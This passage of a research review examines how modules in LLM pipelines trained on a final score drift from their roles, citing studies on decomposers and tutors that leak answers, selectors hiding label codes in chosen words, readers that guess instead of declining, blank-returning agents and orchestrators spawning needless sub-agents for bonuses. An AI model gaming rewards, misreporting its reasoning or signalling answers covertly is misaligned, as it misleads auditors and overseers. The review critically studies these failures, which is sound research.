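The weight updates are ambiguous too. With the penalty, updates from successive epochs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.07, close to that of random directions. Cao and colleagues infer that little else remained to be learned once insertion was unavailable. But an overly strong penalty that kept the decomposer from learning anything consistent would also produce low similarity. Cao and colleagues also report that ordinary updates aligned with a "drift direction" (+0.50) and penalised updates did not (−0.06). The positive figure partly reflects how the direction was defined, since they computed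 it by averaging ordinary updates from the epochs of fastest drift.

A more direct test would leave the trained decomposer unchanged and replace each name it inserts with the correct "#1" or "#2" before the solver reads the message. This would show how much accuracy depends on the names. Cao and colleagues do not report such a test. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that the pipeline learned far less in ten epochs when a penalty held the decomposer close to its original use of the prompt.

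### Which departures break the role

Naming Pecos County broke an explicit rule in the prompt, but the solver still had to find the final answer, Crockett County. If the decomposer had asked about Crockett County by name, the solver would only have had to copy it. The published example counts an intermediate answer as a violation, so the rate of 0.60 doesn't show how often the decomposer gave away the final answer. Even the first sub-question mentions Texas, which the original question doesn't. This seems harmless and even useful, since California also has a town called Imperial.

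Whether inserting an intermediate answer into a sub-question does harm depends on why the designer wanted sub-questions. Insertion can make parallel work easier, although Cao and colleagues argue that it defeats parallel work. A sub-question that contains "Pecos County" can run at once, while one that contains "#1" has to wait for the solver's first answer. Insertion does more damage to the record of the reasoning. An auditor would see the solver's answer to the first sub-question, but the pipeline didn't use that answer, and nothing in the list shows where the decomposer found the county. If the decomposer misread the passage, the solver couldn't correct the mistake.

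There may also be good reason for a decomposer to depart from its designer's idea of a sub-task. In *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example*, Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026) studied small neural networks that write short programs from examples of inputs and outputs. To turn the list 9, 1, 4, 0, 1 into 14, 4, for example, a program can subtract 2 from each number, keep the positive results and double them. A decomposer predicts the list that the next step should produce (the subgoal), and a second network, the synthesizer, writes that step. Zenkner and colleagues froze the synthesizer and rewarded the decomposer for subgoals from which the synthesizer gave the correct step a high probability. They also trained the decomposer to imitate reference subgoals.

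On one set of tasks, this decomposer matched the reference subgoals only 31.7% of the time, compared with 79.2% for a decomposer trained by imitation alone. Yet the system solved 73.6% of the tasks with this decomposer, compared with 66.5% with the imitation-trained one. A role penalty for any departure from the reference subgoals would have prevented this improvement.

The same results also show something closer to drift. The synthesizer wrote exactly the reference step 87.2% of the time, although the subgoal matched the reference only 31.7% of the time. So in at least 55% of cases, the synthesizer wrote the right step from a subgoal that did not match the step's actual result. This caused no error, because the system then runs the program and ignores the predicted list. But anyone who read the subgoals as an explanation of the program would be misled.

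When Zenkner and colleagues removed the imitation part of the training in a single-seed run, the decomposer collapsed to degenerate subgoals and the system solved fewer than 20% of the test tasks. These networks are far smaller than language models, and the reward used a known correct program at every step, so the setup is only loosely comparable to a pipeline trained on one final score. A smaller experiment with Llama-3.1-8B had a similar result, with 69 of 200 tasks solved instead of 61, also with one seed.

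Another decomposer wrote out the full solution. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write sub-questions for mathematics problems, and rewarded it when a separate copy of the model then found the answer. One problem describes a class of 50 students, of whom 28 take part in a mathematics contest, 21 belong to a science club and 6 do neither. In one version of the training, the model's sub-question for this problem was a complete worked solution, ending with the answer that 5 students do both. This is a single example, and Chen, Qin and colleagues do not report how often that version produced full solutions.

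That version rewarded the decomposer based on a single attempt and dropped a check on its output format. The standard version kept the check and rewarded the decomposer if any of several attempts succeeded. For the same problem, the standard version produced two vague questions about how to apply set theory.

The toy model suggests why the number of attempts matters. Suppose the second model succeeds 40% of the time with a fair hint and 80% of the time with a worked solution. With one attempt, writing the solution raises the expected reward by 0.40. With eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is 98% with the fair hint, so writing the solution adds less than 0.02. Chen, Qin and colleagues found no phrases such as "Answer is" in the standard decomposer's output on four test sets, but that check would miss a name slipped into a question, as in the Pecos County example.

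### Tutors that give away the solution

Training a tutoring model on a student's success creates the same incentive. The tutor is upstream of the student, though they exchange several messages instead of passing data once. A tutor's role is more demanding than a decomposer's because a good tutor often has to withhold the answer.

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a 7-billion-parameter tutor on mathematics problems with a frozen 8-billion-parameter model as the student. After each conversation, the student tried the same problem again with the tutor's messages still in its context. The tutor's reward was the student's success rate, minus a penalty if a judging model rejected the conversation for giving away the answer or poor teaching. A different judging model measured answer leakage on 500 test problems.

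| Tutor | Conversations that leaked the solution | Gain in the student's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.3% | 11.3 points |
| No penalty | 89.5% | 36.2 points |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 25.1% | 30.9 points |
| Penalty of 1.25 | 15.1% | 29.1 points |
| Penalty of 1.5 | 5.4% | 21.2 points |

Without a penalty, training tripled both leakage and the student's gain. Some tutors trained with little or no penalty also left the student only a trivial last step, such as "2+3=?", even when prompted not to.

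The result of the method behind the 86% claim also depends on the size of the penalty. Training without a penalty added 24.9 points to the untrained tutor's gain. With a penalty of 0.5, leakage fell below its starting level and 21% of that improvement was lost. With a penalty of 1.5, 60% was lost. If we compare training with and without a penalty, as Cao and colleagues did, leakage would explain about a fifth of the improvement in the first case and three fifths in the second. Some difference is expected because the stricter penalty removed more leakage, but it may also have discouraged useful help.

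Another approach is to make it useless for the tutor to give away the answer. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) tested the student on a variant of the problem with different numbers or a different story. During the test, the student could see its own messages from the conversation but not the tutor's. A judging model also checked that the tutor's statements were correct and that the tutor had not handed over the solution. A conversation that failed either check received a fixed penalty instead of the usual reward.

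The new test did not stop leakage by itself. A 4-billion-parameter tutor trained without the two checks gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% for the full method. The student's gain was almost the same, at 0.23 and 0.25 of the possible improvement. When Macina and colleagues restored the checks but tested the student on the original problem, the leakage rate was 47%. They ran each version only once, so small differences mean little.

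Macina and colleagues explain the 61% by noting that training does not remove a behaviour that doesn't lower the score. In the toy model, this is the case where $a = b$, so the average update is zero and the rate changes only randomly. Leaked material can also still help when the tutor's words are hidden, because a student can copy the method into its own message, which remains visible during the test. The results don't show whether training raised the leakage above its starting level. The untrained tutor leaked in only 17% of conversations, but 70% of its messages reached the student empty and so couldn't leak anything.

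Leakage rates from different experiments are hard to compare. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues (2025) measured 29.3% for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while Macina and colleagues (2026) measured 93% for the same model. The later experiment used a different judging model and longer conversations, and it counted a tutor as handing over the solution if it left only trivial work. Under these conditions, a tutor trained in the 2025 project leaked in 83% of conversations, only ten points less than the model it started from. A penalty can therefore look much more successful under one definition of leakage than under another.

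### An earlier version of the problem

Researchers met a similar problem before language-model pipelines existed, in systems meant to explain their own predictions. A selector network chose a few words from a text, and a predictor network classified the text from those words alone. The chosen words were supposed to be the reason for the classification. Training rewarded both networks for correct predictions and limited how many words the selector could choose.

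Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, pointed out that the selector could predict the label itself and encode it in its choice of words. For example, it could choose the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. The predictor would then be right every time, even though the chosen words explained nothing. They found signs of this in an existing system that classified the appearance of beers from reviews. The selector tended to choose colour words, apparently using some colours for good reviews and others for bad ones. The code did not carry over well to new reviews, where accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a model that read the whole text.

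The effect was clearer when they gave the selector a prediction of the label before it chose any words. With a tenth of each review selected, accuracy rose from 82.05% to 87.10%, while the share of selected words that annotators had marked fell from 86.14% to 68.37%. They then added a third network that tried to predict the label from the unselected words, and trained the selector to make that network fail. A selector that passes on a code leaves the real evidence among the unselected words, where the third network can use it. With this change, the share of selected words that annotators had marked recovered to 85.67%, and accuracy fell by only about one point, to 86.16%.

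Both networks in these systems learned together, so they could develop a code that people wouldn't recognise. The decomposer in the MuSiQue pipeline wrote "Pecos County" in plain English, so Cao and colleagues could find it by searching for the name. That search would miss the answer if the decomposer had learned to signal it through its choice of wording.

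## Readers that stop relying on retrieved evidence

A reader at the end of a pipeline can make the earlier modules' work useless by answering from what its model memorised in its original training. Cao and colleagues measured this in a second pipeline and found that a reader trained on the final score alone followed its passages much less than one that was also penalised for departing from its role. The unpenalised reader also appears, from their numbers, to have learned to guess when its passages contained no answer, because the score did not reward it for saying that the answer was missing.

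### When memory pays better than reading

In the earlier mountain example, training favoured answering from memory because it was right slightly more often than reading. An imperfect retriever can widen this gap considerably, because a reader that answers only from its passages declines when they don't settle the question, and scores 0. If the retriever finds passages that settle the question with probability $\rho$, and the reader answers correctly from them with probability $c$, its expected score is $\rho c$. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $c = 0.9$, that is 0.45, which is lower than the 0.5 expected from random guessing on yes/no questions.

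A reader scores higher still if it uses good passages and guesses when the passages fail. Its score is then $\rho c + (1-\rho)m$, where $m$ is its accuracy without passages. In this example, that is 0.70 if the guesses are coin tosses. Training on the score therefore strongly favors guessing over declining to answer. It favors ignoring good passages only if the reader answers more accurately from memory than from those passages, or if it can't distinguish good passages from bad ones.

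### The retrieval experiment

The pipeline has a query writer, a keyword search tool, and a reader. The query writer and reader are separately trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and the search tool stays fixed. Cao and colleagues used the yes/no questions from HotpotQA. They trained the modules to imitate examples for three epochs, then ran ten epochs of reinforcement learning with three random seeds, and tested on 176 questions.

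The study used two probes. The evidence-swap probe replaces the passages with ones that imply the opposite answer, for example by placing Mount Diablo in Nevada, and measures how often the reader gives the new answer. The random-passage probe supplies an unrelated passage and measures how often the reader still gives the original correct answer.

| | Before any training | Final score only | With role penalty |
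|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the pipeline | not reported | 0.447 | 0.380 |
| Follows swapped evidence | 0.659 | 0.589 | 0.869 |
| Correct with a random passage | 0.205 | 0.187 | 0.030 |

Cao and colleagues also report that evidence-following fell from 0.86 to 0.54 during reinforcement learning. The untrained model scored 0.659, so the imitation stage had probably taught the reader to follow its passages more closely. Reinforcement learning then reversed that gain and left the reader following its passages less than the untrained model did.

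With 176 questions, the standard error of a proportion $p$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{176}}$$

This gives 95% intervals of about ±0.07 around 0.589 and ±0.05 around 0.869. The gap of 0.28 between the two readers is about six standard errors, far too large to come from the choice of questions. The accuracy difference of 12 questions is much less certain, and could be zero, because its interval is about ±0.10. These are rough figures for a single run. Averaging three seeds removes some of the noise, but every seed used the same 176 questions.

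The experiment with different penalty strengths only partly agrees with the main table. Its reader without a penalty followed swapped evidence 75% of the time and had an accuracy of 0.34, while the main table has 0.589 and 0.447 for what should be the same setting. Sampling of questions could explain the difference between 0.54 and 0.589, but hardly the one between 0.589 and 0.75. Different seeds could explain that one, and so could an earlier checkpoint, since the decline was gradual. In this experiment a mild penalty improved both numbers, to 0.90 and 0.41. The penalised reader therefore followed its evidence more in both experiments, but drifting away from the evidence improved accuracy in only one of them.

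The swap score is also hard to interpret. A reader that ignores its passages can score below 0.506, which Cao and colleagues treat as the floor for such a reader. A reader would score 0.506 by giving the same answer every time, but one that knew every true answer and ignored the passages would score 0, because the swap reverses every correct answer. A score near 0.55 could therefore come from a reader that follows the passages on half of the questions and its memory on the rest, or from one that has learned to say "yes" to nearly everything. Separate scores for questions whose original answer was "yes" and "no" would help distinguish these two readers, but Cao and colleagues don't report them.

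### Guessing instead of declining

An accuracy of 0.447 on yes/no questions is lower than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The reader must often have given no usable answer, probably in part because it was prompted to say when the passages don't support one. If 80% of the answers given were right, the reader answered only 56% of the questions, and the penalised reader 48%.

The random-passage probe supports the same conclusion. A reader that always said yes or no would be right about half the time with an unrelated passage. The penalised reader was right 3% of the time, so it must have declined almost always, as its prompt instructed. The unpenalised reader was right 18.7% of the time. It could have accurately recalled the answers to about a fifth of the questions or guessed blindly on 37% of them, so the result doesn't establish Cao and colleagues' conclusion that it answered from memory.

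The published numbers allow a rough estimate of where the extra accuracy came from. If the penalised reader is right 86.9% of the time when retrieval succeeds, as with the swapped passages, and 3% when it fails, as with random ones, its overall accuracy of 0.380 implies that retrieval succeeded for about 42% of the questions. If retrieval succeeded equally often for the unpenalised reader, that reader was right about 81% of the time with good passages and 18.7% without them. Compared with the penalised reader, it gained about 0.09 in overall accuracy from the questions where retrieval failed and lost about 0.02 from the others. On these assumptions, its whole gain came from answering questions that the penalised reader declined to answer.

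That doesn't explain the swap probe, because the swapped passages support an answer and a reader that had only stopped declining would still follow them. The reader probably stopped declining to answer, which raised its score, and also came to rely less on clear passages, possibly as a side effect. Recording wrong answers and refusals separately would settle much of this.

### Search agents that stop declining

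Most other evidence comes from search agents, which are single models that search, read and answer in one long conversation. They have no separate reader, but developers often train them on whether the final answer is correct, too.

Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, worked out when such an agent should answer. Let a correct answer earn 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer $-\lambda$. An answer that is right with probability $p$ has the expected reward $p - (1-p)\lambda$, which is positive only if

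$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

An ordinary correctness score has $\lambda = 0$, so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than a refusal. Penalizing refusals and wrong answers equally doesn't help. *TruthRL* (2025) points out that if both earn −1, they get the same advantage, so training doesn't favor one over the other.

Yang and colleagues removed the passages that state the answer and gave a 7-billion-parameter model the option to decline. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, its refusal rate fell from 47% to 3–14% across three seeds. But every model they tested declined only 5–10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present. Much of what training removed was therefore a general tendency to decline, and losing some of that was beneficial.

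A smaller comparison shows the same trade. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BAPO*, gave 80 questions to a 7-billion-parameter model and to a version of it that other researchers had trained for correct answers. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 33 | 41 |
| Declined | 15 | 3 |
| Wrong | 32 | 36 |

The trained agent was more useful by the usual measure, but it also gave four more wrong answers. With so few questions, the drop in refusals is clearer than the change in right or wrong answers. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports the same drop in refusals on unanswerable mathematics problems, in models without a search tool.

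A reward for declining can restore some refusals, but its size is hard to set. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent from scratch with a reward of only 0.05 for declining. The agent declined 99.9% of questions and got none right. Yang and colleagues explain why such a small reward can have a large effect. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the size of the reward for declining cancels out in a group where every attempt either fails or declines. If one attempt in eight declines, its advantage is about +2.6 whether the reward for declining is 0.05 or 0.9 higher than for a wrong answer. An agent that rarely succeeds produces many such groups early in training.

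Zhang and colleagues had more success when they first trained the agent to imitate a stronger model's searches, then based the reward for declining on how often the agent could already answer each question. Refusals rose from 1.2% to 19.2%, and accuracy fell from 55.2% to 52.9%. Per 1,000 questions, the agent gave 23 fewer correct answers and 157 fewer wrong ones. An ordinary correctness score would rank it below the agent it improved on.

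### Finding evidence and using it

An agent that never declines to answer may still read carefully. Yang and colleagues tested this by adding short passages to Wikipedia that all stated the same false answer. They left the passage with the true answer in place and looked only at questions that each agent had answered correctly before the change.

| | Before reinforcement learning | After training on exact match |
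|---|---|---|
| **One false passage** | | |
| Found the true passage | 52.6% | 72.0% |
| Gave the false answer after finding it | 39.2% | 27.0% |
| Gave the false answer without finding it | 52.2% | 56.8% |
| **Eight false passages** | | |
| Found the true passage | 20.1% | 31.2% |
| Gave the false answer after finding it | 30.8% | 33.7% |
| Gave the false answer without finding it | 69.7% | 81.9% |

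Training on the final answer made the agent better at finding the true passage in both cases. With one false passage, it also made the agent less likely to give the false answer once it had found the true passage. But when the agent never found the true passage, training made it more likely to repeat whatever it had found. This agent relied too much on its documents, which is nearly the opposite of a reader that ignores them, but both answer when they should search further or decline to answer.

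Yang and colleagues then trained agents on examples of searching past the false passages, followed by reinforcement learning that gave a higher reward for correct answers when the agent had found the true passage. With eight false passages, these agents gave the false answer 28.9% of the time, compared with 67.7% after exact-match training. When they removed the penalty for wrong answers in a single run, the agent resisted the false passages as well as before, but its refusal rate on questions with missing evidence fell from 39.6% to 20.6%. An agent can therefore decline less often and still look for evidence, which is a reason to measure the two separately in a pipeline as well.

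Other studies use a judging model to check whether an agent's reasoning depends on what it retrieved. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, found that a 7-billion-parameter agent trained only on outcomes used supporting evidence in 21.9% of its runs. After they added a reward for steps that became less probable under the model when the search results were hidden, the rate rose to 60.7% and average F1 rose from 0.372 to 0.504. The true gain in F1 is probably smaller, because plain GRPO reached 0.429 with the same model elsewhere in their experiments. The 21.9% figure also doesn't separate runs that ignored supporting evidence from runs that never found any.

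In Zhou, Feng and colleagues' *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a similar reward raised the share of reasoning steps that used the search results from 0.608 to 0.697, and accuracy from 0.431 to 0.447. Another version of the same agent, trained with an extra reward for correct formatting, was about as accurate (0.436) but used its results in only 0.363 of the steps. When Zhou and colleagues read this agent's output, they found that it often went straight to the next search without writing anything about the last results, so some of the gap may be a difference in what the agent wrote down.

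Neither study measured the same model before reinforcement learning, so these low rates don't show that training lowered the use of evidence. Guo and colleagues did follow another agent through training and found that it reasoned increasingly from memory, but that agent also received rewards for each step towards the correct answer.

The same gap affects the evidence from larger models. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested agents built on recent large models and found that when they retrieved supporting evidence, they used it less than a third of the time. Without any tools, six models solved an average of 26.1% of the questions in at least one of four attempts. With a search tool stripped of all supporting documents, they solved only 6.2%. An agent that relied only on memory would have stayed near 26%. These agents started from their own guesses, but irrelevant and misleading documents could still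 make them abandon answers they knew.

### When training favours memory

Reinforcement learning does not inherently push models to rely on memory. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, showed this with small models trained from scratch on text puzzles, where they knew exactly what the models had learned and what the best choice was. In these puzzles, a familiar tool, such as a key, usually works but sometimes fails, either by bad luck or because the rule has changed. After a reliable tool fails once, trying it again is the better choice, and reinforcement learning lowered the chance of switching tools from 22% to 10%. After two failures, switching is better, and reinforcement learning raised the chance of switching from 56% to 77%.

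The result was different when the original training data rarely showed a switch at the right time. If at most 1 in 232 such decisions included the switch, none of 90 runs learned it, and reinforcement learning made it even rarer. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it at the 1-in-232 level. A reader may face a similar problem. Ordinary question sets seldom contain passages that contradict what the model correctly remembers, so following a passage against memory seldom earns a reward. This is only an analogy, because the puzzle models are tiny and retrieve nothing.

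Answering from memory can even earn a reward that careful reading would miss. *ConvMem* (2026) describes a question about a filmmaker whom the supplied document calls "Lev Yilmaz". The dataset's official answer was "Levni Yilmaz", so an exact-match score would have marked the document's spelling wrong. An agent trained by reinforcement learning gave the official answer. *ConvMem* attributes this to memorised training labels, though the model could also have seen the name in its original training.

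Skipped searches are weaker evidence of drift. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that two search agents wrote fewer distinct queries as training went on, and treated this as a failure to explore. But in *MMSearch-R1* (2025), the agent learned to answer more questions correctly without searching, which the paper presents as a benefit because it avoids unneeded searches. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes several methods that teach agents to search only when their own knowledge is insufficient.

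Some designers want a reader to overrule its passages. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) trains a model to use helpful passages but keep its remembered answer when they mislead. If such a reader had memorized Mount Diablo's correct location, it would ideally reject the passage that puts the mountain in Nevada, and the evidence-swap probe would count that as a failure.

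## Modules that stop contributing or only appear to work

A reader that ignores its passages still answers the question, but a module trained on a shared final score can also do almost nothing and earn the same reward as the modules that did the work. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning had described this "lazy-agent problem" by 2018, mostly in teams whose members act at the same time. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found it in two language-model modules that take turns. This surprised them, because a useless reply becomes part of the next module's input and can spoil the rest of the run. Rewarding modules for being active is an obvious remedy, but it can produce work that only looks useful.

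### A reasoning agent that returns blanks

The system they studied, ReMA, solves mathematics problems with a planning agent and a reasoning agent. The planner proposes a step, the reasoning agent carries it out, and the two alternate until the planner writes a finish marker. The reasoning agent then gives the final answer. Both agents use the same weights and differ only in their prompts. Training assigns every turn in a run the same advantage, which depends only on the final answer.

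In one problem, the task was to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. After training, the planner did the whole calculation in its first message. It accounted for the repeated L but not the repeated E, and got 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoning agent returned a blank. The planner then wrote the finish marker, and the reasoning agent gave 2,520 as the answer. The correct answer is 7!/(2!·2!) = 1,260, and a reasoning agent that counted the letters could have found it. In other runs, the reasoning agent summarised or copied the planner's message.

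The decomposer in the MuSiQue pipeline took over the work of a much weaker solver. In ReMA, the same model acts as both planner and reasoning agent, so a difference in ability can't explain the reasoning agent's blank replies. But the planner goes first, and if the model can solve the problem, it can do so in its first message. ReMA's original prompt also didn't tell the planner to leave calculations to the reasoning agent, so the planner arguably stayed within its role. The reasoning agent was prompted to reason step by step, so its blank replies did not follow its instructions.

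### Measuring influence by hiding a step

Zhang and colleagues measured how much each agent contributed by hiding one step at a time. A language model uses attention to draw on earlier text when it predicts the next word. The researchers blocked all attention to the words of one step and recomputed the model's predictions for the next step. They defined the hidden step's influence as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without it.

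Suppose the model gives the next word a probability of 90% when the step is visible and 30% when it is hidden, with the remaining probability on a single alternative. The divergence is about 0.79. If hiding the step only lowers the probability to 88%, the divergence is about 0.002. A copied message usually scores low, because the original is still visible when the copy is hidden.

Both agents had substantial influence before training, but after ReMA's training the reasoning agent had much less than the planner. When Zhang and colleagues tracked a 7-billion-parameter model through training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly, then fell steadily towards zero, while the planner's grew. The reward in that experiment also collapsed to zero after 150 steps, so a more general breakdown may have caused some of the later decline.

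Influence is an imperfect measure of usefulness, because a reply that correctly confirms the planner's calculation may barely change the next step, while a wrong calculation can change it a lot. The measure also covers only the next step, so it misses results that matter later. Laziness is the likely explanation for the low scores only because the transcripts also contain blanks and copies.

The effect on accuracy was small:

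| Version | Score on MATH500 | Problems solved out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0 | 375 |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4 | 372 |
| ReMA with prompts against laziness | 75.6 | 378 |
| New method, Dr. MAMR | 78.4 | 392 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the change from 75.0 to 74.4 as a drop in performance, but the difference is only three problems, and the standard error of each score is about ten problems. ReMA's training raised the average score over seven test sets from 50.2 to 52.0. The effect of the prompts against laziness is also hard to interpret. The reasoning agent was instructed never to return a blank, but the planner was also instructed not to calculate the final answer, so either instruction could have narrowed the gap in influence.

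A comparison with a single agent is better evidence that the second agent, which did the reasoning, added little. The same 7-billion-parameter model, trained alone with ordinary GRPO, averaged 55.1 on the seven test sets, three points more than ReMA. The single agent also scored higher with 3-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models, by 3.1 and 0.8 points.

### The bias towards runs with fewer turns

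Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to a divisor in ReMA's training objective. The agents decide how many turns to take, and the algorithm averages over the turns of each run so that long runs don't dominate the update. If $Z_t$ is the raw update from turn $t$ and the run has $T$ turns, that turn contributes

$$g_t = \frac{Z_t}{T}$$

Take two runs that begin identically and earn the same reward, one with 2 turns and one with 6. If their raw updates at a given turn are equally large, that turn counts for 1/2 in the short run and 1/6 in the long one, so it has three times as much effect in the short run. The theorem states this for any pair of lengths. With $S$ for the short run and $L$ for the long one,

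$$\frac{\|g_t^S\|}{\|g_t^L\|} = \frac{T_L}{T_S}\cdot\frac{1}{\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\|Z_t^L\|}{\|Z_t^S\|}$$

The short run has more effect when $\kappa < T_L/T_S$, which is 3 here. If the long run's raw update were four times as large as the short run's, the short run would have 3/4 as much effect as the long run.

The theorem covers the size of an update but not its direction. Zhang and colleagues' formula implies that when both runs fail, training penalises the short one more, although they write that it penalises the short one less. With an advantage of −1 and equal raw updates, each turn of the short run gets −1/2 and each turn of the long run gets −1/6. The divisor therefore gives short runs larger per-turn updates than long ones, whether they succeed or fail.

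A toy model shows when this adds up to a preference for short runs. Suppose that at some point the reasoning agent either returns a blank, which leads to a 2-turn run, or works through the step, which leads to a 6-turn run, and that both choices succeed equally often. Let $q$ be the probability of a blank, and $a$ the average advantage of the runs that reach this point. If a single weight $\theta$ sets $q$, as in the toy model of the decomposer, its average change is

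$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta] = \eta\,q(1-q)\,a\left(\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{6}\right)$$

This is positive only if $a$ is positive, meaning that runs reaching this point do better than the other runs on the same question. This is true for the reasoning agent when the planner has just put a correct answer in its first message. Blanks then become more common even though they add nothing. After a bad first message, $a$ is negative and the same divisor favours the longer run. At the first choice of a run, the average advantage is zero, so the divisor favours neither length.

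The theorem therefore explains how a blank reply can beat an equally successful one, but not which agent will become lazy, because the divisor applies to both in the same way. Laziness also doesn't appear in the theorem, so Zhang and colleagues need a separate observation to connect the two. They observed that in the first 20 training steps, runs with blank or copied replies had fewer turns than other runs. Easy problems could produce the same pattern, since they need fewer turns and leave the reasoning agent less to do.

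The bias also arises only when runs differ in length. In the fact-checking pipeline of Ziems and colleagues, every complete run has the same number of calls, so dividing by the number of turns would scale them all equally. Their whole-run variant divides by the number of tokens, so it could still favour brief outputs in successful runs.

### Removing the divisor and rewarding influence

Dr. MAMR, the new method, removes the divisor and makes two other changes. First, it adds a small reward for influential steps. A single run gives a noisy estimate of a step's influence, so the method averages over steps with nearly the same meaning in other runs. This idea comes from Shapley values, which divide a team's result among its members. The formula as printed would favour the least influential steps, but this is presumably a sign error, because influence rose during training. Second, the method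 lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier replies and start again. The agent earns a reward for restarting if hiding those replies makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

Zhang and colleagues tested versions of the 7-billion-parameter system that each lacked one change. The averages below cover the four test sets they used for these versions.

| Version | Average score |
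|---|---|
| ReMA | 41.0 |
| Dr. MAMR | 50.0 |
| Dr. MAMR with the divisor put back | 45.0 |
| Dr. MAMR without the influence reward | 43.6 |
| Dr. MAMR without restarts | 47.2 |

Restoring the divisor lowered the score by five points, but that version still scored four points higher than ReMA, so the divisor explains at most part of the difference. Two of the four sets have only 30 and 40 problems, so one more correct answer on either moves the average by more than half a point.

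These are also scores for accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often each version returned blanks. As evidence that Dr. MAMR reduced laziness, they report that both agents' influence rose during training. But the method rewards influence directly, so influence would rise whether or not the messages became more useful. The gain in accuracy is better evidence of useful work, but it could also have come from an earlier stage of training, in which they taught the model to restart using examples where GPT-4o had inserted bad reasoning followed by a recovery.

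They also tried grading every turn with a separate model that judges reasoning steps. Training collapsed within about 30 steps, and they blame reward hacking. But the published formula adds the grade to the ratio of new to old probabilities, a ratio that GRPO uses to control the size of the update. This could destabilise training even if no agent had learned to exploit the grader.

### Sub-agents created to earn a bonus

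The Chinese company Moonshot had to deal with both idle and needless modules when it trained a model to manage other models. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), by the company's Kimi Team, describes an orchestrator that creates sub-agents, gives each a subtask and combines their results. Training updates only the orchestrator. The sub-agents are frozen copies from earlier in training, and the training algorithm treats their outputs like any other tool's results. The team froze them to avoid unstable training and having to divide credit for one result among many sub-agents.

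Even when a sub-agent is frozen and can't learn to contribute less, the orchestrator can stop using it. The Kimi Team calls it serial collapse when the orchestrator does everything itself. Feng and colleagues' search system also stopped calling one of its modules, after a shared baseline made training unstable. Serial collapse can happen without such instability, because an orchestrator that is still bad at dividing work often does better alone, so training makes it delegate less.

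The Kimi Team's first remedy was a bonus for creating sub-agents. A bonus of this kind invites what they call spurious parallelism, a form of reward hacking in which the orchestrator creates many sub-agents without dividing the task in a meaningful way. They added a second bonus for subtasks that the sub-agents complete, so that the whole reward is

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

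where $r_{\text{perf}}$ scores the final result. Over the course of training they reduced $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero.

In the following example, which uses invented numbers, both weights are 0.2 early in training. Useful division succeeds 50% of the time at first, because the orchestrator isn't yet good at dividing work, and 80% of the time later. Working alone succeeds 60% of the time throughout.

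| What the orchestrator does | $r_{\text{parallel}}$ | $r_{\text{finish}}$ | Early reward | Reward without bonuses, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Works alone and creates sub-agents with impossible subtasks | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Works alone and creates sub-agents with trivial subtasks | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Divides the work usefully | 1 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

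Without bonuses, working alone would score higher early on, 0.60 to 0.50, and the orchestrator might never practise dividing work. With only the first bonus, assigning impossible subtasks would score higher than dividing work usefully, 0.80 to 0.70. Adding the second bonus would reverse that order, but assigning trivial subtasks would then score highest. Reducing the bonuses to zero removes this advantage but doesn't make needless sub-agents score worse than working alone, so an orchestrator that had learned early on to create them might continue.

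The Kimi Team also limited the length of a run in a way that makes needless sub-agents less attractive. They count critical steps, which include only the slowest sub-agent in each parallel group:

$$C = \sum_t \big(m_t + \max_i s_{t,i}\big)$$

Here $C$ is the number of critical steps, $m_t$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$, and $s_{t,i}$ is the number that sub-agent $i$ takes in that stage. If the orchestrator uses one step to start three sub-agents that take 10, 12 and 8 steps, the stage counts as 13 critical steps. An agent working alone would need about 30 for the same work. In its announcement of the model, Kimi describes this limit as a bottleneck that makes sequential work impractical. Adding ten sub-agents that each stop after one step would leave the count at 13, so the limit neither rewards nor penalizes them, even though they use computing power.

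Outsiders can't tell how well these measures worked. Zhang points out in the survey of multi-agent training that Moonshot has not published the schedule for reducing the bonuses, or enough about its data and ablations for others to reproduce the training. The description of the reward in *Kimi K2.5* also omits the size of the bonuses, a definition of a completed subtask and how often either failure occurred. It is also unclear what earned the first bonus. Zhang describes it as a reward for genuine speed-up, but the Kimi Team calls it an "instantiation reward", which suggests that creating a sub-agent was enough.

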